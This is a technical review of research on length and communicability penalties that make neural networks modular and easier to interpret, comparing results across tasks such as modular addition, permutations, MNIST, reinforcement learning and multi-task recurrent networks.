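LeWi did best of the methods that were not given the structure, except on the last function, which has no smaller parts. Across 32 randomly generated structures, brain-inspired modular training and L1 were level, at 0.247 and 0.244, although brain-inspired modular training did better in two columns of the table. LeWi scored 0.197 on the same structures. Freezing LeWi's positions, or replacing its connections with a random sparse set, made it worse on functions with smaller parts, so sparsity alone does not explain its gain.

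The researchers also grouped neurons by position and compared the links between groups with the true structure. On the tree, 68% of the links they found were correct, and they found 58% of the true links. In a separate test, they replaced part of a hidden layer's activity with activity from another input and checked whether the output changed as the true function's would. LeWi generally did better than an ordinary network, at least for the earlier steps of the calculation. But the replaced parts were directions that could involve neurons from anywhere in the layer, not groups of neighbouring neurons, so the test does not show that each spatial group has a separate role.

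Zhou and colleagues tested LeWi on 17 simulated tasks, mostly in control, navigation and manipulation, using networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. LeWi predicted better than an ordinary network on 16 of the tasks. Compared with brain-inspired modular training, it did better on 12, tied on 1 and did worse on 4. LeWi does not save computation during training, because it still evaluates every possible connection between adjacent layers. It can also get stuck, much as fixed layouts do, because a connection outside the radius receives no gradient. Two neurons that start too far apart will therefore connect only if their other connections happen to move them close enough.

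## What the length penalty finds in small feedforward networks

Liu and colleagues tested brain-inspired modular training, which combines the length penalty with swaps, on eight small tasks. They knew the structure of most of these tasks in advance, so they could compare it with the wiring that emerged. Every experiment ran on a laptop processor, usually for minutes and never for more than two hours.

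In the preprint, Liu and colleagues judged modularity by eye. They added a measured score and averages over several runs after a journal reviewer asked for both. The table gives their averages over five random seeds. Performance is mean squared error for the formulas and the regression task, where lower is better, and accuracy for the other tasks.

| Task | Performance: no penalty | L1 | Full method | Newman's Q: no penalty | L1 | Full method |
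|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with independent parts | 0.0052 | 0.0079 | 0.0074 | 0.207 | 0.512 | 0.581 |
| Formula with shared parts | 0.000011 | 0.000012 | 0.000080 | 0.151 | 0.456 | 0.543 |
| Formula with nested parts | 0.00012 | 0.00018 | 0.0013 | 0.145 | 0.328 | 0.392 |
| Two moons | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.291 | 0.289 | 0.338 |
| Addition modulo 59 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.194 | 0.435 | 0.535 |
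| Permutations of four objects | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.129 | 0.371 | 0.634 |
| Regression from one example | 0.000078 | 0.000072 | 0.00018 | 0.085 | 0.083 | 0.161 |
| Handwritten digits | 98.5% | 98.4% | 98.2% | 0.073 | 0.099 | 0.238 |

The full method has the highest Q on every task, but L1 alone accounts for 71% to 82% of the increase on the three formulas and modular addition. Distance seems to matter more for the permutations, the transformer and the digits. Even there, short wires can raise Q without creating distinct groups, as Betzel and colleagues showed with their lattice. The reviewer also asked how many modules each network had, but Liu and colleagues did not report a count.

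### Formulas with known parts

For the formula tasks, the networks learned to predict a formula's value from inputs drawn at random between −1 and 1. One task had two outputs, x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³, which share no inputs. The trained network split into two parallel parts, one fed only by x₂ and x₄ and the other only by x₁ and x₃. This is the clearest separation in the paper. The two parts have no visible connection, so silencing one should not affect the other's output.

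In the task with shared parts, the three outputs were x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃². Only three neurons in the second hidden layer stayed active, and each computed one of the squares. The network was sparse enough for Liu and colleagues to write down how it approximates a square:

x² ≈ 0.35 × SiLU(1.41 × SiLU(2.64x) + 1.99 × SiLU(−1.80x + 0.05)).

One neuron in the first hidden layer responds mainly to positive x and another mainly to negative x. A third neuron, in the second hidden layer, adds their signals and produces an approximate parabola. For x = 0.5 the expression gives 0.24, and for x = −1 it gives 0.97. These neurons have clear roles, but they do not match the outputs one to one. Silencing the neuron for x₁² would damage all three outputs, while silencing the one for x₃² would damage only the third.

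The nested formula was √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²), the distance between two points. A network can calculate it by first finding the quantity under the root. The third hidden layer ended up with a single active neuron, whose activation closely tracked that quantity, and the part of the network after it approximated the square root.

With this structure, the mean squared error rose about tenfold, from 0.00012 to 0.0013, which takes the typical error from about 0.011 to 0.036 on outputs between 0 and 2.8. That may be acceptable for discovering the shape of a formula, but less so for making accurate predictions. In their reply to the reviewers, Liu and colleagues concede that the cause could be sparsity or modularity, because the method encourages both. L1 also makes networks sparse and raised the error only to 0.00018, which suggests that modularity was the cause. But the full method may have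 penalised the weights more heavily on average, so this comparison isn't conclusive.

### A boundary between two crescents

The two moons task asks a network to separate two interlocking crescents of points on a plane. The trained network needed only six hidden neurons. Liu and colleagues describe three phases of training. For about 1,000 steps, the network mainly fitted the data. It then became sparser until about step 3,000, while keeping connections to the outputs for both classes. After that, it dropped the connections to one of the outputs.

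The last phase makes sense because the predicted class depends only on the difference between the two outputs. A network can therefore save wiring by holding one output constant and varying only the other. Liu and colleagues then set the surviving weights to zero one at a time, redrew the boundary between the classes, and found that removing any one weight could cause misclassifications. The network had lost its redundant weights but had not divided into one module per crescent.

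### Three modules that need one another

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock. On a clock with 59 hours, 40 + 30 gives 11. The name is unrelated to modularity in networks. Liu and colleagues trained a network on 80% of the 3,481 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. The network looked up an embedding, a list of 32 trainable values, for each number and passed the two embeddings through two hidden layers.

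The trained network looked like a tree with three roots. The roots were small groups of embedding neurons, which Liu and colleagues labelled A, B and C. When they plotted the embeddings of all 59 numbers, the values in A and in B formed circles, and those in C formed a bow tie in three dimensions. Other researchers had found rings in such networks, but only after using a statistical procedure to find revealing combinations of neurons. Here the rings were visible directly in the neurons' values, probably because the L1 penalty also applied to the embeddings.

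Liu and colleagues then removed one module at a time. Accuracy fell from 100% to 15.25% without A, 29.33% without B and 33.67% without C. This surprised them, and they concluded that the modules work together in a way similar to majority voting, in which several voters correct one another's errors.

Several votes may help because a wrong answer that scores almost as high as the correct one in one vote can score much lower in another. Nanda and colleagues, whom Liu and colleagues cite, had shown that networks trained on this task use trigonometric identities to add numbers as angles. Suppose a module scores each possible answer by the cosine of its angle from the correct sum. On a circle where consecutive numbers are adjacent, the correct answer scores 1 and its two neighbours score 0.994, so a slight error could change which answer wins. On a second circle, where consecutive numbers are 17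 places apart, those neighbours score −0.24. The closest wrong answers on the second circle are 7 too high or too low, but they score only 0.73 on the first. Adding the two scores raises the correct answer's lead over its closest rival from 0.006 to 0.27.

This calculation is idealised, since Liu and colleagues did not work out how their own network combines its modules, but it fits the results of removing modules better than strict majority voting does. If each of three modules usually gave the right answer on its own, the remaining two would still get most sums right after one was removed. The collapse in accuracy suggests that each module supplies only partial evidence, and that the correct answer scores highest only when the network adds all the evidence together.

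The same numbers show that the modules do not divide the sums among themselves. The three drops in accuracy add up to about 222 percentage points, but they would add up to 100 if A handled some sums, B others and C the rest. On average, a sum therefore fails in more than two of the three removals, and at least a fifth of the sums fail in all three. The modules are separate in the wiring and each has a recognisable geometry, but all three serve the same ability, so nobody could remove one ability from this network by deleting a module.

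### Different networks from nearly identical starts

Liu and colleagues also tested whether training on modular addition produces the same network every time. They fixed the initial weights, added random noise with a standard deviation as small as one part in a million, and trained again. The modules mostly stayed in the same positions, but the wiring from the second layer to the output was quite different. Liu and colleagues conjecture that training has many branching points, where a tiny change can send the network towards another solution. Swaps could add to this sensitivity, since a tiny difference in wiring cost can decide which of two neurons moves. They do not report the same test for networks trained without the penalty, so the method may not be responsible.

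With entirely different random seeds, the number of modules also varied. It was usually odd, which Liu and colleagues take as support for majority voting, because an odd number of voters cannot tie. That reasoning works for a choice between two options, but it is weaker for 59, where three modules can each vote for a different answer, and it does not apply if the modules contribute graded scores. More usefully, every network had a similar tree structure, with many copies of a pattern in which three first-layer neurons feed one second-layer neuron.

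The features that recur across training runs can show what kind of solution the task tends to produce, but explaining a particular network requires a new analysis after each run. One of the journal's reviewers expected the range of outcomes to widen as networks grow, until no typical structure remained. Liu and colleagues replied that theory is needed first to establish which differences between networks are superficial and which are fundamental.

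### Nine neurons for 24 permutations

The group S₄ consists of the 24 permutations, or rearrangements, of four objects. Applying two of them in succession always has the same effect as applying a single permutation in the group. Liu and colleagues trained a network to identify that permutation, using the same set-up as for modular addition.

Only nine embedding neurons remained active. This number looks meaningful because each permutation in S₄ corresponds to a rotation or reflection of a tetrahedron, which can be written as a 3-by-3 matrix with nine entries. Multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for the combined permutation. Liu and colleagues say the match agrees with earlier evidence that networks learn such representations.

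Their appendix complicates this reading. They searched for the weighted sums of the table's nine numbers that best reproduce the nine learned values. The best fit, which was the same from 100 random starting points, left 56% of the squared size of the embeddings unexplained. One neuron shows why an exact fit is impossible. Its value is 1 for permutations that take an even number of exchanges and −1 for those that take an odd number. This sign is the table's determinant, which involves products of the entries, and no weighted sum of the nine entries can produce it.

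The other eight neurons are close to 1 or −1 for some permutations and close to 0 for the rest, and the permutations that activate them form subgroups or related sets. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network combines several representations because the mixture is sparser than any single one. The effective size, a measure of how many values account for most of an embedding's magnitude, is about 80 for the learned embedding and 108 to 153 for three versions of the tetrahedral representation. If so, the penalty influenced which solution the network found as well as how clearly its structure shows, and the match at nine could be partly a coincidence.

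### A transformer and a digit classifier

Training on the remaining tasks produced sparser networks but fewer identifiable parts. In the transformer task, the network received one worked example, x₁ and y₁ = w × x₁, and then a new number x. It had to work out the multiplier w from the example and predict w × x. Researchers call this in-context learning because the network finds w while processing the input, without changing its weights. The transformer had two layers, each with one attention head.

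The penalty left few neurons active, so Liu and colleagues could quickly find where information about the multiplier w might be. Several active neurons were correlated with w, but none determined it alone, and w had no module of its own. Pairs of neurons jointly encoded it in a nonlinear way.

The experiment also required changes that would matter in a larger model. Liu and colleagues removed layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers that rescales activations, because it works against sparsity. This caused no trouble with two layers, but they left finding a principled solution to later work. They also kept x₁ away from zero, since finding w means dividing y₁ by x₁, and when they allowed values near zero, predictions for those values were poor.

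The digit classifier used MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. In the preprint, accuracy was 98.5% without the method and 98.0% with it, and the drop was slightly smaller in the five-seed averages. The network lost its connections to pixels at the border of the image. Those pixels are always blank, so L1 should remove their weights too. About 38 neurons in the first hidden layer kept large weights, and they responded to patterns more complex than simple edges.

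Most weights were negative in the middle layer and positive in the last. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a mismatching strategy, in which the absence of certain patterns counts as evidence for a digit. They do not know why it arose or whether other networks use it. They identified modules with separate roles in the formula tasks, but not here. The reviewer who worried about larger networks noted that this one, the largest of the set, was already harder to interpret.

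### Does the method help automated searches?

People cannot inspect large networks by eye, so the method would be more valuable if it also helped automated searches for circuits. Nainani tested this on MNIST with five networks, one for each training method Liu and colleagues had compared.

To find a circuit that detects closed loops, he paired digits that differ mainly in whether a loop is complete, such as 8 with 3 and 6 with 5. He then used activation patching, which copies neuron activations from the network's run on the 8 into its run on the 3. The neurons that moved the output furthest towards the output for the 8 formed the circuit. He also searched for a circuit that detects straight lines, using pairs such as 4 and 9. The logit difference in the table measures how far the circuit's logits (raw output scores) are from those of the whole network, so lower is better.

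| Network | Loops: logit difference | Loops: search time (seconds) | Lines: logit difference | Lines: search time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 ± 1.98 | 95.4 | 7.12 ± 1.59 | 86.5 |
| L1 | 2.34 ± 0.49 | 94.3 | 1.38 ± 0.27 | 86.1 |
| L1 with swaps | 1.95 ± 0.28 | 94.8 | 1.69 ± 0.38 | 86.9 |
| Length penalty | 1.80 ± 0.29 | 94.3 | 1.47 ± 0.32 | 86.5 |
| Length penalty and swaps | 1.27 ± 0.18 | 93.8 | 1.33 ± 0.30 | 84.5 |

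The largest improvement comes from L1. Adding the length penalty and swaps nearly halves the difference for loops, from 2.34 to 1.27, but for lines the change from 1.38 to 1.33 is well within the error. The full method produced the sparsest circuits, with about 98.5% of possible connections absent, compared with about 95.5% for L1. Nainani notes that sparser networks yield sparser circuits, so the sparsity of these circuits reflects the network as much as the search.

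The error ranges also leave out variation between training runs, because Nainani obtained them by resampling the images 50 times, not by retraining. Each row describes a single trained network, and given the results with one-in-a-million noise, a second network might not score the same. Comparing L1 with L1 plus swaps gives a rough idea of the possible spread. Swaps without a length penalty should not change what a network learns, yet these two networks differ by 0.39 on loops and by 0.31 in the opposite direction on lines. The full method's lead of 1.07 over L1 on loops is well above those differences. Its lead of 0.53 over the length penalty without swaps is less convincing.

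The full method also had the shortest search times, but by less than 3%, which Nainani attributes to a smaller search space. If sparsity shortened the search in proportion, the reduction would be far larger, and timing differences of this size can have other causes. In the same experiments, the network trained with the full method took 65.8 seconds to classify 500,000 images and the L1 network took 64.7, even though length penalties and swaps play no part after training. These reductions in time are small, whereas the networks with swaps took much longer to train and needed almost 1.5 times as much memory during training.

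Nainani is also concerned that if a network has few active neurons, each one may have to serve several unrelated functions. A sparse circuit would then still be hard to understand, and neither the logit difference nor the number of connections would show this.

### Later tests outside the original tasks

Liu and colleagues say that they studied toy problems and that the method might not work at larger scale. They ask whether fine-tuning with the penalty could make large language models easier to interpret, and suggest that large networks may need modules within modules. Published follow-ups seem to have used networks far smaller than large language models. The 256-neuron layers in Zhou and colleagues' simulated tasks are among the larger ones, but there they measured prediction error, not what the modules did.

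*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* is the most informative follow-up on whether modules do distinct jobs. It applies the method to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to choose rewarding actions. The networks had two hidden layers of 32 neurons and steered an agent through small grids. In one task the agent had to reach the correct one of two keys, and in two others it had to avoid moving obstacles, in two or three dimensions. With a strong enough penalty, the networks divided into one module for each axis of movement.

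Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle switched off a module by setting all its parameters to −50. Disabling one module cut forward and backward moves by 83% in a three-dimensional obstacle network, and up and down moves by 95% in a key-finding network. The agents in the obstacle tasks succeeded less often, but the share of their actions that ended in failure did not rise, so the remaining modules still produced sensible actions. In modular addition, by contrast, removing any module ruined most answers. These results match the structure of the tasks. In the obstacle and key-finding tasks, each axis has its own input coordinates and output actions, much like the formula with independent parts, whereas modular addition has a single answer that depends on every input.

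The researchers also separated the effects of distance and swaps more fairly than the original experiments. They made the penalty about ten times weaker in the networks without distance, where it would otherwise have been stronger on average, and compared networks with similar success rates. Both distance and swaps reduced the connections between modules, though the benefit shrank as the penalty grew. Only distance improved the match between groups of connected neurons and groups of neurons with correlated activity.

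At the penalty strength where modules first appeared, success rates fell by 11.4% and 12.5% in the two obstacle tasks and by 0.8% in the key task. Between 89% and 96.5% of the parameters had been removed at that strength. A network trained on the video game Pong, which needs movement along only one axis, formed a single module. Its sparse wiring was still useful because it showed that the network depended heavily on the position of the opponent's paddle. The opponent always followed the ball in training, so its position was a reliable clue there but would fail against a player with another strategy. Removing that input and retraining the network reduced its performance only slightly.

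## Functional groups and spatial groups in networks trained on many tasks

In the obstacle and key-finding networks, each module had its own input coordinates and its own actions, so the form of the task nearly determined the split. A network that performs many tasks through the same inputs and outputs is a better test, because any groups that form must reflect the computations the tasks require. The tasks also share subtasks in which groups can specialise, and a group that handles one subtask should matter only for the tasks that need it.

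### Twenty tasks with shared parts

The usual set of 20 tasks comes from Yang and colleagues, who assembled it in 2019, mostly from animal experiments. Two rings of input neurons encode stimulus directions, with one ring for each of two kinds of stimulus, such as motion and colour. Another input signals when to hold still, and one input per task indicates which task to perform. The network responds by signalling a direction on an output ring or by continuing to hold still.

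| Family | Number of tasks | What the network has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 3 | Respond in the direction of the stimulus: immediately, on cue or after a delay |
| Anti | 3 | Respond in the opposite direction, with the same three timings |
| Decision | 5 | Choose the stronger of two simultaneous stimuli, in some tasks ignoring one ring or combining both |
| Delayed decision | 5 | Make the same choices with a delay between the two stimuli |
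| Matching | 4 | Respond or hold still depending on whether two successive stimuli match in direction or category |

Four of the five families include tasks that require remembering a direction through a delay, and two require comparing strengths. An efficient network could therefore develop one group of neurons for memory and reuse it across families. The groups to look for correspond to subtasks, and a single task may need several groups.

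### Grouping neurons by task variance

To find such groups, researchers measure each neuron's task variance. They run the trained network on one task with many stimuli, calculate the variance of each neuron's activation across stimuli at each moment, and average the result over time. If a neuron's activation is always 0.2 for half the stimuli and 0.8 for the other half, its task variance is 0.09. If the activation stays at 0.9 for every stimulus, the task variance is 0, even though the neuron is highly active.

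Each neuron thus has 20 values, one per task. The researchers divide these by the neuron's largest value, so that only their relative sizes matter, and use a standard clustering procedure to group neurons with similar patterns.

Task variance shows in which tasks a neuron carries information about the stimulus, but not how the network uses that information. Two neurons in the same group may respond to different directions and have different connections. Neurons that signal only which task is under way or how much time has passed have zero task variance, so the analysis drops them, although the network may depend on them.

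Yang and colleagues found functional groups in networks with no spatial layout. They trained 256 networks with different settings, and the activation function affected the number of groups most. With ReLU or softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, over 80% of the networks had more than five groups. With tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1, or a version of tanh without negative values, about 80% had only two, the minimum the procedure allowed. The strength of an L1 penalty mattered much less. Functional groups can therefore form without a length penalty, but such a penalty could affect where their neurons are located.

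### A sheet of 400 neurons

Liu and colleagues tested this in *Growing Brains* by applying brain-inspired modular training, including swaps, to their recurrent network with 400 hidden neurons on a 20-by-20 sheet. They set λ to 0.00001 and A, the strength of the extra penalty on distance, to 1. This penalty applies only to connections between hidden neurons, so only these connections can draw neurons together. *Growing Brains in Recurrent Neural Networks for Multiple Cognitive Tasks*, a shorter version of the paper by Liu, Khona and colleagues, divides the grid distance by 20 instead of 400. This supports the earlier conclusion that the 400 is a misprint and that adjacent neurons are 0.05 apart.

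With that spacing, the penalty on a connection is 1.05 times the plain L1 penalty between adjacent neurons and 1.6 times at a distance of 0.6. The preference for short connections is therefore mild, since a long connection needs only about one and a half times the task gradient of a short one to survive.

After training, only about 100 neurons were still important, meaning that each neuron's task variances added up to more than 0.001. They lay in the middle of the sheet, and training had pruned the neurons around the edge. Connection strength fell quickly with distance but had a second peak at a distance of about 0.6, which Liu and colleagues think probably comes from connections between modules.

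The geometry of the sheet could also explain the strong connections at 0.6, but the important neurons occupied only part of the sheet, which makes this less likely. On a full 20-by-20 grid, the most common distance between pairs of neurons is 12 steps, or 0.6. More pairs at that distance means more chances for a strong connection, even if training does not favor it. If the important neurons filled a 10-by-10 block, the most common distance between them would be 0.3. A more direct test would be to check whether the strong connections at 0.6 join different functional groups.

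### Comparing the layout with random shuffles

Clustering by task variance ignores position, so Liu and colleagues needed a separate test of whether functional groups also lie together in space. They used two measures, both of which are lower when the groups are more compact:

- **Isolated neurons:** the share of neurons with no member of their own functional group among their eight neighbours.
- **Spatial size:** the average size of the functional groups on the sheet. For neurons on a line, the researchers used the variance of the positions within each group instead.

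The two measures detect different problems. For example, a group of ten neurons scattered over the sheet as five adjacent pairs has no isolated neurons but a large spatial size.

The share of isolated neurons also depends on the number of groups. Suppose 100 neurons are arranged randomly in a square block. With ten equal groups, about 45% of the neurons away from the edge would be isolated, compared with about 10% with four groups. For a baseline, the researchers randomly shuffled the important neurons 10,000 times and recalculated both measures each time.

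Only the network trained with the length penalty did better than its shuffled versions, with values well below their range on both measures. The networks trained with L1 or no penalty fell within the range of their shuffled versions, as expected from permutation symmetry.

The description suggests that the important neurons only traded places with one another. If so, their concentration in the middle of the sheet cannot explain the result. Shuffling them over all 400 positions would have made the test much easier to pass, because any compact set of neurons would then look unusually well grouped. All 10,000 shuffles rearrange one trained network, so they show that its layout is very unlikely to be random, but not how reliably training produces such a layout.

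L1 training does not sort neurons by position, so the L1 comparison also leaves open whether the length penalty changes the wiring in a way that matters for grouping or only reveals groups that L1 produces anyway. The researchers could have tested this by swapping neurons in the trained L1 network to shorten its connections, then comparing the network with its shuffled versions. If it also beat them, the length penalty would only have revealed the groups; otherwise, the penalty would have changed the wiring in a way that matters.

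### Fixed local connections and harder tasks

Researchers can also impose locality before training. In *Winning the lottery with neural connectivity constraints*, Khona, Chandra and colleagues (2022) multiplied the weights of recurrent networks by a fixed mask of ones and zeros that allowed only nearby neurons to connect throughout training. Under a length penalty, by contrast, a long connection can survive if it helps the task enough. The second peak at 0.6 could not appear under a mask that allowed only shorter connections.

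Khona and colleagues found that networks with local masks learned faster, but networks with random sparse masks did nearly as well. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having few connections rather than short ones. Clune and colleagues found much the same when they penalised the number of connections instead of their length.

They also showed that the 20 tasks are easier than they look, since a network can solve them with hidden neurons that connect only to themselves. Groups with similar task variance appear even among neurons that have no connections to one another. Neurons can therefore belong to the same functional group without exchanging signals, for instance because they receive similar inputs.

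A neuron's connection to itself has no length, so if the network had used only such connections, the length penalty would not have favored placing any neuron next to another on the sheet. Neurons in the same functional group did end up near each other, which suggests that the trained network used connections between neurons and that these tended to link neurons with similar task variance.

Khona and colleagues extended the 20 tasks into a harder set that makes such connections necessary. Liu and colleagues trained a network on 84 of these tasks with the length penalty. It performed well on most of them, and its functional groups again lay closer together than in the shuffled layouts, so spatial grouping also occurs with tasks that need more communication between neurons.

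### Does the layout improve the trade-off?

A stronger penalty generally makes a network sparser but increases its error, so Liu and colleagues plotted error against sparsity for a range of networks. They measured sparsity by the number of active neurons and by the total length of the active connections.

| Layout and tasks | Error against sparsity, compared with L1 | Functional groups closer together than in shuffles |
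|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional sheet, 20 tasks | Better on both measures | Yes |
| Line, 20 tasks | Similar | Yes |
| Line, 84 harder tasks | Similar | Yes |

*Growing Brains* claims better performance than L1 in its abstract, but only the first row supports this. The network trained on the 84 tasks also had its neurons arranged on a line, so its result does not show that the advantage disappears when tasks get harder. The advantage may depend on arranging the neurons on a sheet, where each has more close neighbours. Training a sheet network on the 84 tasks would separate the two explanations.

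Even on the sheet, part of the advantage in total connection length arises because the L1 networks are unsorted, which leaves their connections longer than necessary. The number of active neurons does not depend on position, so the improvement on that measure is better evidence that the length penalty helps the network itself.

A similar trade-off between accuracy and sparsity would be good enough for most purposes. If the length penalty gives functional groups a location without making the network less accurate or less sparse, the value of the layout depends on whether the groups are useful for understanding or changing the network.

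### From neighbouring neurons to separate jobs

The shuffle test shows that neurons with similar task variance lie together. Task variance alone doesn't establish that silencing one group would damage the tasks it appears to serve and spare the others, and *Growing Brains* reports no such experiment. A neuron's activation may vary with the stimulus even though the rest of the network makes little use of it, and a neuron with constant activation may be essential because it keeps others above the level at which they respond.

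Yang and colleagues silenced groups in their networks, which had no spatial layout. In one example, two decision tasks used the same stimuli, but each required the network to ignore a different ring. Silencing one group made the network fail one of these tasks and left the other decision tasks intact. Silencing a group active in both impaired all the decision tasks. Task variance can therefore identify groups with separate roles, as well as a shared group whose loss affects a whole family of tasks. The same experiment on the sheet would show whether its spatial groups have similar roles.

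Short wiring alone does not ensure functional modularity either. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, networks with moderately high structural modularity sometimes had almost no functional modularity, and only extremely sparse connections between modules guaranteed it. A distance penalty also does not necessarily confine each task to one region. In *Cortically-Embedded RNNs for integration of cortex-wide neuroscience data*, Sevenster, Thrivikraman and colleagues (2025) found activity distributed across the cortex in networks with realistic brain geometry.

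Silencing groups of neurons may miss a division of labour in some networks. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained recurrent networks on 11 of the tasks and tried to disrupt an Anti task and a decision task separately. They scored how selective the damage was, with higher scores for cleaner separation. Silencing groups chosen by task variance scored 0.59 in softplus networks but 0.00 in tanh networks.

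Saha and colleagues then removed patterns of activity that could involve every neuron, instead of removing whole neurons. The score for the tanh networks rose to 0.37 when the patterns had to be at right angles to one another, and to 0.47 without that restriction. These networks separated the two tasks, but not into different sets of neurons.

When tasks share the same neurons, rearranging those neurons cannot give each task its own region. A length penalty could still help by changing the weights during training. Like L1, it favours solutions with few connections, which may lead to different neurons handling different tasks. Testing this would require training tanh networks with and without the penalty, then silencing groups of neurons and comparing how selectively this impairs individual tasks.

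## Adding a communication term in recurrent networks

The length penalty on each connection depends only on that connection's weight and length. In *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links between structural and functional neuroscience findings*, Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues (2023) added a factor that depends on the rest of the network, measuring how easily signals can pass between the two connected neurons by any route. They wanted to model brains, not to make artificial networks easier to take apart. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *AI system self-organises to develop features of brains of complex organisms* (2023) describes the result as a very simplified version of the brain.

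### From absolute weight to communicability

The penalty multiplies three numbers for each connection between hidden neurons:

total loss = task loss + γ × sum over connections of (|weight| × distance × communicability).

Here γ sets the strength of the penalty. The first factor alone would give the L1 penalty on the recurrent weights, and the first two together would give the wiring cost. The 100 hidden neurons sit on an evenly spaced 5 by 5 by 4 grid, and the distance between two neurons is measured in a straight line. If neighbouring neurons are 1 apart, the longest connection is about 6.4 long.

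A neuron's connection to itself has length 0, so its wiring penalty is zero, whereas L1 penalises it like any other connection. This difference could matter because a neuron can use a self-connection to hold a value in memory, and self-connections alone were enough for the 20 cognitive tasks.

The third factor, communicability, takes two steps to calculate. The first is to divide each absolute weight by the square root of the product of its two neurons' strengths, where a neuron's strength is the sum of the absolute weights of its connections. This stops a few very large weights from dominating the result. The second step is to take the matrix exponential of the table A of these normalised weights:

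C = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + A⁴/24 + …

The table I has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each entry of A² is the sum of the values of all two-step routes between a pair of neurons, where a route's value is the product of the normalised weights along it. A³ does the same for three-step routes, and so on. A route can use the same connection more than once. The divisors grow with route length, so longer routes count for less.

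In a chain of three neurons with both connections of weight 1, the middle neuron has strength 2 and the end neurons have strength 1, so each normalised weight is 1/√2, or 0.71. For a linked pair, the direct route contributes 0.71, three-step routes contribute 0.12 and longer ones about 0.01, which gives a communicability of 0.83. The two end neurons have no direct route, but the two-step route between them contributes 0.25 and longer ones 0.02, which gives a communicability of 0.27.

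Adding a connection between the ends makes a triangle. Every neuron now has strength 2, every normalised weight is 0.5, and each pair of neurons has a communicability of 0.70.

### Which connections become expensive

The extra connection in the triangle adds routes between every pair of neurons, yet the normalisation lowers the communicability of the two original connections from 0.83 to 0.70. A connection scores highly when it makes up a large share of the strength of both its neurons, and each new connection to those neurons reduces that share. The same calculation gives the following values for some other small networks, again with every weight equal to 1.

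| Wiring | Connection | Communicability |
|---|---|---|
| Two neurons joined only to each other | The only one | 1.18 |
| Chain of three | Either one | 0.83 |
| Triangle | Any side | 0.70 |
| Two triangles joined by a bridge | Side that does not touch the bridge | 0.64 |
| Two triangles joined by a bridge | Side that touches the bridge | 0.57 |
| Two triangles joined by a bridge | The bridge | 0.38 |

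In the last network, the bridge has the smallest penalty of any connection when all have equal weight and length. It also lowers the penalties on its neighbours. If every connection has length 1, the total penalty for the two triangles is 4.22 without the bridge and 3.94 with it. Adding the bridge lowers the total until the bridge is about 1.7 times as long as the other connections. A plain length penalty would always increase when the bridge was added, because the penalties on the other connections would stay the same.

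This example has only six neurons, but it suggests that the communication factor favors some long links between groups over complete separation. Here the penalty is lower with the bridge, even though removing it would make the network more modular, raising Newman's Q from 0.36 to 0.5.

Communicability also changes the overall size of the penalty. In a network of 100 neurons with equal weights, each pair has a communicability of 0.017, so the full penalty is almost 60 times smaller than the wiring cost with the same γ. As training removes connections, each remaining connection makes up a larger share of its neurons' strength, and its communicability rises. The effect of a given γ therefore depends on the penalty, the size of the network and the stage of training.

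### A thousand networks on one decision

Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues trained 1,000 networks with the full penalty and 1,000 with an L1 penalty on a one-choice inference task. The network sees a goal in one of the four corners of a small grid for 20 time steps. The goal then disappears for 10 steps, and the network sees two possible moves for another 20. It then has to choose the move that leads closer to the goal, which requires remembering the goal and combining it with the options.

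Achterberg and colleagues found that the networks with the full penalty developed modular, small-world wiring. Small-worldness compares a network with random networks of similar density:

small-worldness = (clustering ÷ clustering in random networks) ÷ (path length ÷ path length in random networks).

Clustering measures how often two neurons connected to the same third neuron are also connected to each other. Path length is the average number of steps on the shortest route between two neurons. A score above 1 means the network has many tight local groups without unusually long routes between them.

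A network can also have a high small-worldness score despite long paths. For example, if its clustering is six times that of a random network and its paths are twice as long, its score is 3. Short local connections also tend to produce clustering by themselves, just as they raise Q.

Even if the full penalty raises modularity on average, a single network trained with it may not be more modular than one trained with L1. If modularity were normally distributed in both groups with the same standard deviation, and the group averages differed by one standard deviation, a random network with the full penalty would be more modular than a random L1 network about 76% of the time. With half that difference, the figure would be about 64%.

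### Neurons that carry several variables

The spatial networks also grouped similar neurons near one another, which is closer to the anatomical modularity that *Growing Brains* looked for. But Achterberg and colleagues found that the neurons used a mixed-selective code, in which a neuron's activation depends on several variables at once, such as the position of the goal and the available moves.

Such a code can hold all the information a network needs even if no neuron represents just one variable. Suppose goal and choice are numbers, and neuron A's activation is goal + choice while neuron B's is goal − choice. Adding the two activations gives twice the goal, and subtracting B from A gives twice the choice, so the pair determines both variables exactly. But silencing A leaves only goal − choice, which isn't enough to recover either variable.

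Achterberg and colleagues describe the code as energetically efficient, which may be an advantage for a brain but is a problem for someone who wants to remove one ability and keep another. If the neurons in a spatial module carry both goal and choice information, silencing the module damages both, even if it has few connections to other modules.

The network also gains little by separating the two variables in the inference task, because every answer depends on both, as in modular addition. The mixed code shows that modular wiring and nearby neurons with similar responses can coexist with neurons that each encode more than one variable, but not that the penalty would prevent separate modules on tasks that can be split into independent parts.

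### Separating distance from communication

A comparison with L1 cannot show whether distance or communicability produced the difference. In *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024) trained networks with four penalties: L1, weight times distance, weight times communicability, and weight times distance times communicability. For each penalty, they trained 1,000 ordinary recurrent networks on the inference task and 100 spiking networks on recordings of spoken digits, raising γ gradually from one network to the next. They report results for ordinary networks that reached more than 90% accuracy and spiking networks that reached more than 45%. The 45% threshold is modest, but guessing would score only 5% because the recordings cover the ten digits in both English and German.

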